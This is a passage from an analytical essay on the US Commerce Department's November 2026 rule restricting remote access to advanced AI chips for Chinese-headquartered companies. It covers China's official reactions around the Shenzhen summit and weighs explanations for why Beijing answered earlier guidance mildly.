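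The rule addresses the gap the May guidance left. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS has not entirely abandoned that position, but it now controls the sale of chips to data centres according to who will use them.

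The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre, wherever it is, will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies covered by the headquarters test.

That limit is low for a company training large models. ByteDance's Malaysian project involves about 36,000 B200 chips, each of which scores above 21,000, for a total of more than 750 million units, over 60 times the limit. Even the 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia would total about four times the limit.

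Spreading the chips across several buildings may not help, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator may have to separate its Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's to know how the rules apply to it.

For a Malaysian cloud company that rents Blackwell chips to Chinese customers, the rule works as follows:

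- If it was already providing them with more than the permitted computing power, it must get a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- If it starts doing so later, it needs a licence for the change, even though the chips are already in its building.
- If it orders more advanced chips, the seller needs a licence because the destination is Malaysia, even if the cloud company has no Chinese customers at all.

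The last requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt if the seller reports them. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. BIS also warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

The rule on remote access is softer in two ways. BIS will review licence applications case by case, whereas it had presumed denial for chip sales to Chinese-owned buyers abroad. It also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. Alibaba and ByteDance rely heavily on such software, so the exemption is of some use to them, but it does not let them train a chatbot.

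BIS described the new control as a "logical extension" of the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers. That fits its purpose, since both are meant to limit the computing power of Chinese companies wherever the chips are. But the difference was large for the companies, because in May BIS confirmed a restriction on buying that had existed since 2023, while in November it restricted rentals that its own opinions had allowed for years. Morrison Foerster also found that BIS had made "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments, which gives Chinese customers and the companies that rent chips to them another reason to complain.

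### The replies of 17 November

Both ministries answered the next day, a Tuesday. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, and promised to take necessary steps to protect China's rights. The Commerce Ministry published a written reply the same evening instead of waiting for its Thursday briefing.

The ministry's statement contains most of what He Yongqian had left out in June. It accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It also said the United States had departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", and expressed strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*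 (2026) reports that China would "take countermeasures" if Washington insisted on going its own way.

The ministry kept some of its old phrases, including those about the trade order and semiconductor supply chains. But it said the threatened countermeasures would defend China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", a weightier phrase than the rights and interests of companies, and one that described the matter as between states.

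Still, the November statement is gentler in some ways than the 13 June one. In June the ministry urged Washington to revoke the Pentagon's designations immediately. In November it did not explicitly demand that BIS withdraw the rule, and said it "hopes" (希望) the United States will return to resolving differences through consultation, according to the Chinese text in Beijing News. The tone was softer even though the rule was likely to do Chinese AI companies far more damage than the Pentagon's list. The most obvious reason is that Trump was about to arrive in Shenzhen.

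### The Shenzhen summit and afterwards

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

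The two earlier meetings had produced much that Beijing would not want to lose. The governments had agreed on the trade and investment boards and the tariff cuts, promised to communicate better about AI risks, and extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, three days before BIS released its rule.

In Shenzhen, Trump praised the board and asked for more purchases from American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and semiconductor controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. The dispute over chips remained unresolved.

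China does not appear to have announced a countermeasure to the November rule by early December. Around the start of the month, the Commerce Ministry said it firmly opposed an American advisory on the risks of doing business in China, according to Xinhua. On 3 December, asked about a closed congressional hearing with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that China's position on American chip controls was consistent (Yicai). The reply was very mild, given that China had threatened retaliation over those controls two weeks earlier.

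It is too early to call the threat a bluff. Nineteen days had passed by 5 December, longer than Beijing took to answer the affiliates rule or the Pentagon's list, but far less than it took to answer some of the telecommunications curbs. Beijing also had reasons to wait. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, and BIS was taking comments on the rule until 19 January. Existing data centres had until February to get licences, so Beijing could first see whether BIS would grant them.

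Beijing could also retaliate without adopting new measures. On 9 November it had extended the suspension of its penalties on the 11 American entities listed in April 2025, but only for two months, Xinhua reported. Unless it acts again, those penalties will return at about the time the truce ends. Letting them return would be an easy way to answer the November rule, but they could also return because the truce collapsed for unrelated reasons, and outsiders might struggle to tell which was the cause.

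### Why the June reply was mild

The ministry has not explained why it reacted so weakly to the 31 May guidance. Any explanation is an inference that can be tested against the other cases.

The briefing format does little to explain He Yongqian's restraint, although spokespeople are brief and careful in public. The ministry's strongest written statements also take the form of an answer to a question, and on 25 June a spokesperson defended countermeasures at the same kind of briefing. The ministry also chose to wait four days for its Thursday briefing in June, though it had replied to the Pentagon's list on a Saturday and to the November rule within a day. The format is more likely a sign that the guidance had low priority, but it doesn't explain why.

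A more promising explanation is that Chinese companies could still rent chips, which Stanciuc points out was legal until November. The May guidance closed off one way of getting Blackwells but left a larger one open. When Washington restricted rentals too, the ministry went straight to a threat. The contrast between May and November is close to a natural experiment, since the same US agency applied the same headquarters test to the same kind of chip.

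The comparison is imperfect because the November rule was also new and affected five other countries. Beijing clearly considers more than the size of the loss. The Pentagon's list did not reduce anyone's computing power, but China retaliated within two weeks. The November rule threatened a large part of Chinese AI companies' computing capacity, and almost three weeks later China had not acted.

The truce does not fully explain why Beijing only protested on 4 June. Beijing did have a lot to protect, including the tariff cuts that He Yongqian welcomed at the same briefing. But the truce was just as valuable on 13 June, when the ministry threatened countermeasures, and on 22 June, when it imposed them. It also did not prevent the August package. An earlier tariff truce was in force in October 2025 when Beijing announced its rare-earth controls.

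The truce explains the scale of China's retaliation better than it explains whether China retaliates at all. In 2026 Beijing targeted defence companies, drones and printers, but did not bring back the rare-earth controls or raise tariffs. Threatening unspecified measures in June would have done the truce very little harm, so the wish to protect it does not fully explain why the ministry made no such threat.

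The remaining explanation is that the guidance mostly restated an old rule. The Huawei case seems to count against this, because BIS was interpreting existing law then too, and the ministry still threatened to respond. But in the Huawei guidance, BIS told companies that using a Chinese chip could be illegal even in China, which most of them had not known. In the guidance of 31 May, it told exporters what several law firms had been telling them for a year. In each of the other five cases, Washington had imposed a restriction or designation that Chinese companies had not faced before, or claimed a power they had not expected.

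This explanation fits the six cases better than the others do. One weakness is that Beijing never acknowledged that the rule was old, and officials in Shenzhen described it as new. The ministry may have understood the law but seen no advantage in saying so, since admitting that the restriction dated from 2023 would have raised the question of why it was protesting now.

China may also have held back because it had no similar measure to impose in return. It could answer a list of companies with its own list, and restrictions on drones with restrictions on drones, but it does not make advanced AI chips that American companies badly need. Rare earths would give it comparable leverage, but using them would probably end the truce, which was hardly worth doing over a clarification about Malaysian subsidiaries. The same difficulty may help explain the delay in November, when Beijing had a much larger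 grievance but still no easy way to act on it.
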